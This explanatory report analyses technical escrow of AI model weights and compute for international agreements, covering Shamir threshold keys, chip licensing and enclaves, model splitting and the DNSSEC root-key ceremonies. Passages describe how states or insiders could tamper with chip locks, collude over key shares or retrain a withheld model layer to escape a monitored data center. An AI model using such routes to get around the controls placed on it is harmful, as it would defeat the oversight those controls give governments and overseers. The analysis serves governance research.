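# Technical escrow of AI model weights and computing power

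## What technical escrow promises and who could still interfere

Technical escrow holds something valuable under cryptographic or hardware locks that should open for another party on an agreed date or under an agreed condition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines ordinary escrow as an arrangement in which an outside party keeps assets for the parties to a contract. For example, a lawyer might hold a buyer's deposit until the sale of a house goes through. In technical escrow, the locks do part of the lawyer's job, and the deposit is either the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it up) or the computing power needed to train and run such models. The idea is relevant to international agreements about advanced AI in which some states would give something up now and others would give them something in return later.

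### A cap now, access in five years

In a hypothetical bargain, a state agrees to keep its AI training below a fixed amount of computation for five years. In return, the states that already lead in AI (the incumbents) promise to lift the cap after five years and give this state (the recipient) the models or chips they have withheld until then. Drafts of such a cap exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By the paper's estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposed cap has no end date and would last until developers can build superintelligence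 safely, which could take decades. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could change the thresholds in the meantime and would decide when the cap ends for everyone else. A fixed end date is cruder than a judgement about safety, but a lock can be set to open on a date.

By year five the recipient has already kept its side of the deal, while the incumbents still hold what they promised. They may have legitimate reasons to keep it, since the newest models may look more dangerous than anyone expected at the signing, or they may simply want to stay ahead. Patell and Guest study a related promise, an American commitment not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the survival of other states, and describe two ways such a promise can weaken. In the "power shift" problem, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer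 and stronger. In the "type shift" problem, officials leave office, and those who stay can change their aims once dominance comes within reach. Both problems also apply to a promise of access. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* also lists continuing to enforce initial benefit-sharing promises among the difficulties that future AI treaties might face.

Access can also end abruptly. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all its customers because sorting them by nationality would have been difficult. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. No treaty had promised those customers access, so the order did not breach a bargain like the one above, but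 it illustrates what a government can do to a service that runs on machines within its reach. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that when a state provides access over the internet, it keeps full physical and legal control of the data centers, and its assurance that it will not cut anyone off is a political commitment.

With escrow, the incumbents would hand over the weights in encrypted form on the day of signing, or install chips whose permitted use grows on a schedule. Access in year five would then need no further approval. A government that wanted to delay it would have to intervene, perhaps openly, whereas under an ordinary promise it could just let the date pass.

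### How the locks work

A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone with a readable copy and enough chips can run the model, alter it and copy it again. Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key, which is a long number. Many systems use pairs of keys, so that anyone can encrypt a file with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it. An incumbent can therefore encrypt weights for one recipient, or even for particular chips, without holding the key that decrypts them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the version with chips, in which only machines with the right private keys could decrypt the model and run it. It rates the method as unlikely to survive physical attacks on the chips without substantial hardening.

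To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key computes a short code from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder made the code and that nobody has changed the message since. A manufacturer can build the public key into a chip and have the chip reject every command that lacks a valid signature. Whoever holds the private key then controls which commands the chip accepts, even if the chip is on another continent.

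A threshold scheme splits a key into shares so that no single custodian has to hold all of it. For example, seven custodians might each hold one share. Any five can reconstruct the key together, but four learn nothing about it by pooling their shares. The opening coalition is then five custodians, and the blocking coalition is three, because three refusals leave only four willing custodians. Requiring six shares instead of five makes a premature opening harder, but it also lets two custodians block.

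Other locks depend on the hardware. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that should keep its code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which others can check remotely. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, combines such features with an operating license. A security module on the chip checks for a current license, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if it finds none. Much of the technology is already in commercial use, for instance to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones. But CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state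 with escrowed chips in its own buildings could be such an attacker.

Designers also have to decide what a lock does if nobody acts. A fail-open lock opens, as a fire exit should in a power cut, and a fail-closed lock stays or becomes shut, as a vault should. The license that CNAS describes is fail-closed, since a chip without a fresh license stops. A threshold key is also fail-closed, because it opens nothing if the custodians don't respond. This is the wrong default for the recipient in year five, as an incumbent that wants delay only has to send nothing. Designers could instead make the restriction lapse unless it is regularly renewed. Incumbents could fairly object that a war, a bankruptcy or a long network failure might then release capabilities that nobody had decided to release. A lock that fails closed before the agreed day and open after it would suit both sides on paper, but it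 would depend heavily on how the lock gets the date.

### Weights and compute

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI hardware, which is physical and which its owner can keep from others, with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and send around the world. Weights are like data in this respect. Once the recipient has a readable copy, it can make more, and no technical means exists to recall them all. Releasing weights from escrow is therefore irreversible, whether it happens as planned or through theft or error in year two. Afterwards, the recipient no longer needs the incumbents' goodwill to keep the model, and the incumbents cannot correct a mistake.

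Escrowed weights can also become outdated. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained with a given amount of computation more capable each year. A model that was remarkable when the agreement was signed may be ordinary by the time the escrow releases it. The incumbents could deposit newer models along the way, but they would have to decide to make each deposit, and could stall each time. The recipient would also need suitable chips to run the weights.

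Computing power comes from machines that need electricity, repairs and, after some years, replacement, so a recipient can lose access after the escrow opens. Whoever supplies the parts, software updates or licenses can cut off that access. Incumbents may like this about compute, because they could correct an early or mistaken opening by stopping the chips. They could not undo what the chips had already computed, so a recipient that had trained a model and copied out the weights would keep them.

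Who can interfere also depends on where the chips are. If they are in the recipient's territory, the recipient can tamper with them, and if they are in the incumbent's, the incumbent can cut off the recipient's access. A third state could host them, but Harack and colleagues observe that a host can always seize a facility by force, whatever local control the agreement sets up.

Escrow of weights and escrow of computing power can overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes running a model with some of its weights in one party's data center and the rest in another's. Neither party can run the whole model alone, so either can stop its use at any time by withholding its share of the weights, which in effect works like withholding computing power.

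### Six questions for any escrow

The same questions apply to a file of weights in a vault and to a hall of licensed chips.

1. Who can open it early? The opening coalition is one answer. Anyone who can break the lock is another, including a state that takes a chip apart in a laboratory or an insider who copied the key when the custodians first made it. With weights there is a further hole, since the incumbent normally keeps its own readable copy and a thief can go there instead.

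2. Who can block it? Harack and colleagues, writing about licenses for chips, remark that if every key holder must agree, all of them are "implicitly veto holders". With five keys in five places, all of them necessary, an attacker who destroys one has ended all future licenses. A court or a government that can compel enough custodians to withhold their shares has the same power without holding any itself.

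3. Who controls the clock? A lock that opens on a date needs to get the date from somewhere. The owner of a machine may be able to tamper with a clock inside it. If the time comes as a signed message from outside, the sender can hold the message back.

4. Who can change the rules? A schedule in software lasts only until someone with the right signing key replaces the software. In the CNAS design the security module could leave users no choice but to install updates, which is good practice against newly found flaws and also a route by which new restrictions could arrive.

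5. What happens if nobody acts? The answer may differ before and after the opening date, and it may differ between the parts of one system. A fail-open license does little for a recipient whose weights sit behind a fail-closed key.

6. Is the locked thing what the incumbents promised? Nobody can judge an encrypted model by looking at the file, which might contain an older model, a deliberately weakened one or noise. Harack and colleagues treat this as a problem of authenticity and completeness. Completeness is the harder half, as it means showing that nobody held anything back. They also recall that the United States once considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan to help secure its arsenal. Pakistan's government feared that the technology might let Washington prevent it from using its own weapons, and no method available at the time could settle the doubt. A recipient of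 foreign chips has the same worry about a hidden off switch.

### Parts without a whole

Published proposals describe many of the parts of technical escrow. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons forgo them and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which state-of-the-art chips could go to licensed bodies in the participating states after a project has used them to train a frontier model. The weights could follow if security were good enough. Harack and colleagues describe a data center that encrypts all its output with both parties' keys, so neither can read the results alone.

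Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes closer to divided custody. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Each founding member would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The voting rules show why the fourth question should be asked separately from the first two. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could make most of them alone, however widely the key was spread. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

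As of October 2026, no published design appears to combine these pieces into one escrow for a treaty, with named custodians, an opening date, and an assurance that the recipient could keep using what it received. The closest match is a section of *Demonstrating Restraint*, but its escrow runs in the opposite direction, with the United States handing over its own money, assets or computing resources as a pledge and losing them if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest think compute is a promising pledge because the United States could house chips abroad and keep using them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them. They call the mechanism speculative and far outside current national security policy.

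Two of the difficulties Patell and Guest raise also matter for an escrow of access. First, a pledge returned on a fixed date may not restrain a patient state, which can wait to get it back and then attack. In the five-year bargain, the patient party could be the recipient, which has no deposit left to wait for once the lock has opened. Second, a state with powerful AI might take the escrowed assets back by force. Patell and Guest's partial remedy is for the holder to destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack. That works for a pledge, since the point is to deprive the attacker, but in an escrow of access it would destroy what the recipient had waited five years to get.

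## Encrypted model weights with keys divided among states

In the joint project modeled on Intelsat, nobody could decrypt the divided weights unless two thirds of the founding states, or six of nine, agreed. The philosopher William MacAskill set out this rule in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought. The founders would be the five countries that already share intelligence as the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

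The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centers after the project had created AGI. MacAskill qualifies the proposal with "if technically feasible" and describes the mechanism in only a few lines. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he says he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

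As proposed, the plan would not serve as an escrow for countries outside it. It sets no date for opening the weights, and a country that stays out but agrees to stop training frontier models would get restricted access over the internet and a share of the profits, but no part of the key. MacAskill does name custodians and a threshold, which is enough to work out who could open the weights or block their opening.

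### How Shamir's scheme divides a key

MacAskill names Shamir's secret sharing as an example of a suitable method. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock.

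Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on, so people can recover a secret hidden in a curve only if enough of them bring points. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three states should be able to recover it. The dealer (whoever sets up the scheme) picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

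where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. State A receives f(1) = 10. State B receives f(2), which is 13 and leaves 2. State C receives f(3), which is 16 and leaves 5. The secret is f(0), and nobody receives that.

If A and B meet, they know that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. The change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and one step back from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C find the same slope from 5 − 2, and two steps back from B's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. A and C can also recover the 7 from their two points.

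A can't learn anything about the secret from its share alone. Its share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven possible secrets are equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. To require six of nine shares, the dealer would use a curve with five random coefficients instead of one, and a prime much larger than 11.

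In practice, the states would encrypt the weights and divide only the key, as Shamir expected people to do with large data. Each share is about as large as the secret, so dividing a two-terabyte weight file would produce nine shares of two terabytes each, whereas a key today is typically 32 bytes long. The keepers of the internet's root key divide a backup key by the same method. Every founder could then store a complete copy of the encrypted file along with its share of the key, so that no state could block an opening by withholding the only copy. If each state instead stored one ninth of the file, as MacAskill's phrase about distributing parts might suggest, all nine would have to cooperate.

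### Six can open, four can block

With a threshold of six, any four founders can block decryption of the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States. The Five Eyes countries together hold five shares, one too few to decrypt the weights but enough to block decryption. The four chip-supply states can also block it if they act together, and neither group can decrypt the weights without help from the other.

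Votes are divided differently from key shares. Forethought's plan gives 52 percent of the equity to the United States, 15 percent to the other eight founders combined, and the rest to countries in good standing and later buyers. Releasing a model's weights is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes. Everyone except the United States holds 48 percent in total, so the United States can block any release in a vote. But six of the other founders could still meet, pool their key shares and decrypt the weights. This would break the treaty, but the decryption itself doesn't require a vote.

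A release could also pass the vote but fail for lack of key shares. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty text does not. Under the draft, the United States could win a vote against all eight of the other founders with the support of countries that had bought most of the 23 percent on offer to later members. Those eight could then keep the weights encrypted by withholding their key shares. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the count left their stake out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 parts, or 67.5 percent. It could then approve a release alone under the draft text, but would still need five partners to decrypt the weights.

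Drafters could match the keys to the votes by giving some members several shares, as Shamir suggested for company presidents and vice-presidents. Suppose the United States had four shares, the other eight founders had one each, and decryption required nine of the twelve. The other eight together would be one share short, and the United States would need five of them to join it. The United States still could not decrypt the weights alone, but it would have a physical veto as well as its legal one. A recipient waiting for the United States to keep a promise could hardly accept that.

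So far the arithmetic only concerns who is able to refuse. How likely an opening is to fail depends on how likely they are to refuse, and on whether they do it together. Suppose each of the nine refuses with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. The opening fails if four or more refuse:

P(failure) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] = 1 − [0.134 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.176] ≈ 0.086

where P(i) is the probability of exactly i refusals. So the opening would fail about 8.6 percent of the time, which is much better than the 20 percent of a single custodian with the same habits.

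But allies do not decide independently. If the Five Eyes countries always act together, their refusal alone is enough to block. If they refuse with the same probability of 0.2, the chance of failure rises to 20.1 percent, and nine custodians are no more reliable than one. Failure is more likely still if the United States wants a delay, which is the case a recipient would worry about most. The United States would need only three more refusals, and most of the other founders have defense treaties with it, so their probability of refusing would rise above 0.2 if Washington asked them to.

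Theft follows the same pattern. If a thief had an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each state's share, the chance of getting six or more would be about one in a million. If instead a single breach of shared Five Eyes systems, also with a 5 percent chance of success, would expose five shares at once, the thief would need only one more from the remaining four states, and the overall chance would be about 0.9 percent. Shamir thought his scheme ideal for "a group of mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests," which describes the United States and China better than the United States and Canada. A treaty escrow would gain more from a few custodians that distrust one another than from a dozen close allies.

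### What the sealed file contains

All of this assumes that the dealer was honest. A dishonest dealer could hand out shares that don't combine into a key, or shares of a working key to a worthless file. Cryptographers have ways to detect bad shares. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) combines checks against dishonest dealers and shareholders with a way to trace leaks. Such checks can assure nine states that their shares belong to one key, but not that the key decrypts the model the incumbent promised.

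Someone has to test the model before its weights are sealed, without getting a copy of them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. They placed a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, which was meant to hide the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. The evaluation took under two hours. The model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk.

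MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a more recent test on a proprietary model, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts from a safety test suite. Attestation let both sides approve the code before the encrypted prompts and the weights entered Google's enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

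Both trials were about evaluation. The method could be extended to escrow, although nobody appears to have published such a design. After the agreed tests, the enclave would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. It would then encrypt the same weights under a new key, divide the key into nine shares, and sign a record of the scores and the fingerprint. On the opening day, the recipient would check the decrypted file against the fingerprint. If the enclave worked as intended, no person would ever have seen the whole key.

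The recipient would then know that the sealed model had reached certain scores on certain tests, but not whether the incumbent had a better model elsewhere or whether the sealed one had a flaw that appears only on rare inputs. The recipient would also have to trust the enclave, which in AVERI's test belonged to the company whose model was being examined.

### The copies that already exist

Encrypting one copy of a model's weights does not protect the other copies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that many people have access to the weights because collecting data and training a large model takes many teams. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This would reduce the number of people with access, but some would still have it.

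This gap is serious for MacAskill's plan, in which one or more companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract, and half of the computing capacity would be in the United States. An American government that wanted to defect would not need six shares of the key if a contractor on its territory still had a readable copy. The gap matters less in the five-year bargain from the previous section, because the incumbent would openly keep using its model, and the escrow would only have to ensure that the recipient also got one.

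A proposal called model locking would start earlier, during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which AI chips encrypt the weights before anything leaves the chip. Researchers can train and test the model in an authorized environment, but they cannot use it elsewhere until a central or multilateral body issues a decryption key. That body could consist of nine states, six of which must agree to issue the key. Auditors would check that high-risk projects use the locking chips, and inspectors could watch public releases for models that had escaped. Watching public releases would not reveal an incumbent that quietly used an unlocked copy inside its own ministries. Model locking also does not cover weights that developers trained on ordinary chips before the scheme began.

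### Lost shares and renewed shares

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its election. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that three trustees each held part of the key, and that decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. heise online's *WTF* reports that the IACR immediately started a new election and changed the rule to require only two of the three parts.

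The association could ask its members to vote again, but lost shares can make escrowed weights permanently inaccessible. A threshold of six lets the founders lose three shares safely, but not a fourth. After a fourth loss, only the incumbent's own copy could replace the file, and the recipient would again depend on the incumbent's goodwill. Losses also make it easier to block access, since after two losses, two unwilling states are enough. A state that wants to block without admitting it can claim to have lost its share. Regular tests, in which each state proves that it still has a working share, would make that excuse harder to use when the file needs to be opened. A threshold of five would tolerate four losses, but it would also let five states open the file.

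Shares can also leak one at a time over the years. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret, and the states can do this without bringing the key together. In the small example, they could add a second line that passes through zero, such as 5x, to the old one. The line then becomes

7 + 3x + 5x = 7 + 8x (mod 11)

and the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 9. Any two new shares still give 7. A thief who stole A's old 10 last year and B's new 1 today would draw a line through the wrong pair of points and get 8. In a real system each state would contribute a random curve of its own, so that nobody would know the total change.

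Renewing the shares works only if the states destroy their old ones. If six states secretly keep their old shares, they can still use them to open the file, however often the group renews. Shamir similarly remarked that removing the share of an executive who leaves a company works only if the executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. Renewal helps when one state quits the treaty, because its old share is useless as long as fewer than five others have kept theirs.

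States that place weights in escrow for several years should expect such changes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and that it became a private company in 2001. MacAskill's project would begin under an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. They might therefore renegotiate who holds the keys while the weights are still in escrow.

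### Collusion that leaves no trace

A custodian may also hand over its share on purpose. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022) describes how an anonymous offer could tempt a share-holder to sell his share without fear of punishment, because nothing would link him to the sale. Traceable secret sharing, which Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced in 2021, is meant to create that link and produce evidence that a court could examine.

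Suppose three of the nine states put their shares into a device that outputs the key when given three more. If the scheme is traceable, an investigator who obtains the device can identify at least one of the three states by entering test shares and observing the outputs. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extended the method beyond simple thresholds, which would matter for a rule such as "the United States and any five others."

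The tracing guarantees are weaker than they sound. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) found that it is easy to build devices on which all earlier tracing guarantees fail. It proposed stricter definitions and schemes that meet them, but also proved that tracing is impossible under one of its models. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) improved on those schemes and proved another impossibility result, for devices that keep a memory between queries.

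The limit on coalition size matters even more for an escrow among states. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) considers only coalitions below the threshold, because a larger group can recover the secret itself and leak it without leaving anything meaningful to trace. Tracing might expose three states that sell their shares, but six that meet in private could decrypt the weights without a device, and the other three would still believe that the file was sealed. Even with a smaller group, the investigator would first have to find the device, and a government that had bought one would have good reason to hide it. A proof of guilt is also less useful against a state than against a company, because a state may refuse to appear in court.

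### Running the model after the key has opened

Someone must combine six shares to decrypt anything. In Shamir's example, a machine that signs company checks assembles a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. Whoever controls the machine that decrypts the weights could instead keep the key or the decrypted weights, and the threshold would then no longer protect the weights. This doesn't matter if the aim is to deliver the weights to a recipient once, but it is a large problem for MacAskill's plan, in which the project would run the model every day while the founders guard against one of their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a quite different plan for an allied project. Licensed companies or public agencies in each country would have the weights, partly because running the model in several places would be faster and more efficient,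 but any of them could then leak the weights.

Researchers have sought ways to use a model without assembling it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists several as forms of shared model governance, in which a model runs only if all parties agree. In secure multiparty computation, the parties hold shares of every weight and calculate on the shares. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers. Secure enclaves are another option, but they have physical weaknesses. The cryptographic methods are slow. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) collected figures showing that a multiplication took more than 24 times as long as normal with multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times as long with homomorphic encryption. Those figures are old, but they explain why the group, most of whom worked at DeepMind,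 tried a simpler method.

One method divides the model itself between two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. At each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation and sends back the corrections for her layer. Neither can run the complete model alone, and the method adds little overhead to ordinary training. However, it lacks the guarantee of Shamir's scheme, because Bob's layers contain information about what Alice's layer must do.

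Martic and colleagues measured how much protection remained with a test they called model completion. They trained a model, reset one part of it to random numbers, and counted the training steps needed to restore its performance. The hardness of completion is the ratio

cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of reaching that performance

for the fastest retraining method available. A value of 1 means that the thief might as well start from nothing, and a value near 0 means that the missing part offers almost no protection.

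For two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 40 percent of the original training, and partial recovery often took much less. Models that had learned to play video games by trial and error were harder to complete, apparently because a model with a missing layer plays too badly to produce useful experience. Recordings of the intact model's games made retraining much easier. The number of missing parameters made hardly any difference. Martic and colleagues tried only four ways of retraining, so a cleverer thief might need far less than 40 percent. The models were also tiny by current standards.

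The finding is relevant to a newer proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which a country runs a small but crucial part of a model, perhaps a single layer, in an internationally monitored data center, while the rest runs unmonitored and possibly in secret. Like Bob, that country could try to retrain the missing part and then do without the monitored center.

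*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) returns to model splitting, for groups that train a model together over the internet. It addresses the risk that a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it has collected every part. As a defense, the system regularly changes neighboring parts of the model in ways that cancel out. In a simple case, one part would double its output and the next would halve its input, so the answer would stay the same. The real system uses large random matrices and their inverses, and then discards them. Parts collected at different times no longer fit together, much as old and new shares do not fit together after a renewal.

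Two language models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters performed practically the same after 10,000 of these changes. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the response time. An attacker who combined parts from different times needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train the model from scratch.

But Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines, and a founding state may control far more. In MacAskill's plan, half of the computing capacity would be on American soil. If a model were split into 16 parts, with four copies of each assigned to machines at random, whoever controlled half of the machines would have about a 36 percent chance of holding all 16 parts at the same moment, and another chance at every reassignment. Parts taken at the same moment fit together, so no retraining would be necessary. Even if it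 were, retraining equivalent to 60 percent of a training run might deter a small group of volunteers, but a government with half of the project's chips could probably carry it out.

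## Two earlier cases of divided keys: the internet root key and the Clipper chip

The nine-state key has only been proposed, but custodians have held divided keys for real systems. Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have helped guard the key that signs the internet's root zone. In the 1990s, two American agencies held the split keys of the Clipper chip, which was supposed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the police listen. Clipper was abandoned within a few years, but the root key is still in use. The custodians in these two cases were not rivals, whereas the parties to an AI treaty would be.

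### How the root key is kept

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of that system, lists the servers responsible for .org, .de and every other ending. A forged answer could send someone's e-mail to an attacker, so engineers added a system of digital signatures called DNSSEC. Signatures at each level authenticate the keys of the level below, and the whole chain depends on one key at the root. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can store the public half of that key and reject signed answers that don't trace back to it.

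Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the Californian nonprofit ICANN, keeps the private half of the root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign on command but never release the key in readable form. The modules are at two American sites. DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *ICANN names trusted community representatives* places the first key ceremony, in June 2010, in Culpeper, Virginia, and *Root KSK Ceremony 58* records one from July 2025 at the western site in El Segundo, California.

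PTI does this work under the name IANA. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in activating a module. Each site has its own seven officers, none of them affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. Each officer keeps a metal key to a deposit box inside the operator's safe. The box contains a credential for the module, such as a smart card. All the smart cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from the boxes and the number of people who must be present. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people: an administrator and a witness to enter the safe room, two controllers to open the safes, and three officers.

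Seven other volunteers hold recovery cards, which they store wherever they choose. If the modules fail, five of the seven can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two of these seven under the United States and the others under New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. The fourteen officers come from thirteen countries, and only one is listed as American. Every recovery holder has to prove once a year that the card is still in safe custody. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also requires them to travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update the card. An escrow among states could test its shares in the same way.

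Ceremonies usually take place four times a year. At each one, the officers and staff use the root key to sign three months' worth of the working keys that Verisign uses to sign the root zone every day. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a typical ceremony takes three to four hours, and the operator asks more than three officers to attend in case a flight is late. The operator also broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes the audit footage.

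PTI calculates that if 5 percent of all the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be below one in a million. This assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for the operator, and might all follow an order from it. The operator would then need only three of the seven officers to go along. At the same rate of dishonesty, the chance that at least three would do so is about one in 270.

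### A stuck safe and other delays

ICANN first planned to change the root key on 11 October 2017. About two weeks before, it postponed the change because new data suggested that many resolvers did not yet have the new key and would stop working properly. The change took place on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN reported only minor disruption, according to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*.

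In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that a failed lock kept them from opening one of the safes. ICANN held the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm, because a February ceremony produces the signatures for the quarter that begins in April, and PTI's rules require every ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it serves. An escrow could copy this margin by having the custodians meet well before the opening date, but they would then be able to open the escrow early.

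The pandemic followed within weeks and, according to ICANN, temporarily forced remote-only attendance at the ceremonies. In April 2020, officers sent their box keys to the operator and watched by video while the staff made signatures to cover nine months instead of three. The officers had agreed to this, and it kept the system running, but for one ceremony the operator held everything it needed to use the root key.

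The next change of key was late because PTI decided to replace its security modules after preparing a successor key in 2023. According to ICANN, the new hardware required a new key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows staff importing the 2023 key in July of that year and generating another in April 2024. A five-year escrow could easily last longer than its hardware. If the old modules held the only key to a file of weights, the custodians could not solve the problem by generating a new one, as ICANN did.

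The replacement key took over on 11 October 2026, the date ICANN (2026) had announced in May. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that four days later ICANN declared the change complete and on schedule, while it looked into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief found two examples in user forums: mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu that could no longer look up signed domains, and a router whose firmware contained only the old key. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

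The change was on time by the schedule of 2026 but years late by older standards. According to ICANN, the original plan was to change the key every three years, and PTI's own rules call for a change after five, but the old key had been signing for eight. None of these delays looks sinister, and the one in 2017 was probably wise, but each time the operator judged whether there was a good reason to wait. PTI notes that every phase of a key change can be postponed or reversed until the old key is revoked. A recipient in year five would find it hard to tell a prudent delay from a self-serving one.

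### What the officers can and cannot stop

The officers make it difficult to use the root key in secret. Dishonest employees can't activate a module without at least three of the cards, which are locked in boxes that only the officers have keys to. If someone forces a box, the officer is likely to notice at the next ceremony. Officers can also refuse to vouch for a ceremony that looks wrong, and tell other engineers why.

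The officers have much less power to block the operator openly. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the case in which too few officers are available before the current signatures expire. If there is no time to reschedule, staff drill open the deposit boxes on film and take out the cards, for which everyone has the PIN. If the sites themselves are out of reach, staff generate a temporary key in another module and publish it for resolvers to adopt. The procedure does not mention officers who refuse to attend, but an officer who stays away on principle leaves the operator with the same expiring signatures as one who is ill, and staff could drill open the boxes in either case.

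The officers also depend on the operator and on the United States for access. They can't hold a ceremony by themselves, and those who need a US visa must keep it valid, so a consular official could keep some of them away. The committee that writes the rules is made up of PTI and ICANN staff. California law governs the practice statement, which lets the operator disclose confidential information if the operator believes in good faith that a subpoena or similar legal process requires it. This information includes private keys and whatever is needed to recover them. The officers keep their metal keys outside the operator's buildings, and the recovery holders keep their cards outside them too. But the operator can drill the boxes open, and it doesn't need the recovery cards as long as its modules work.

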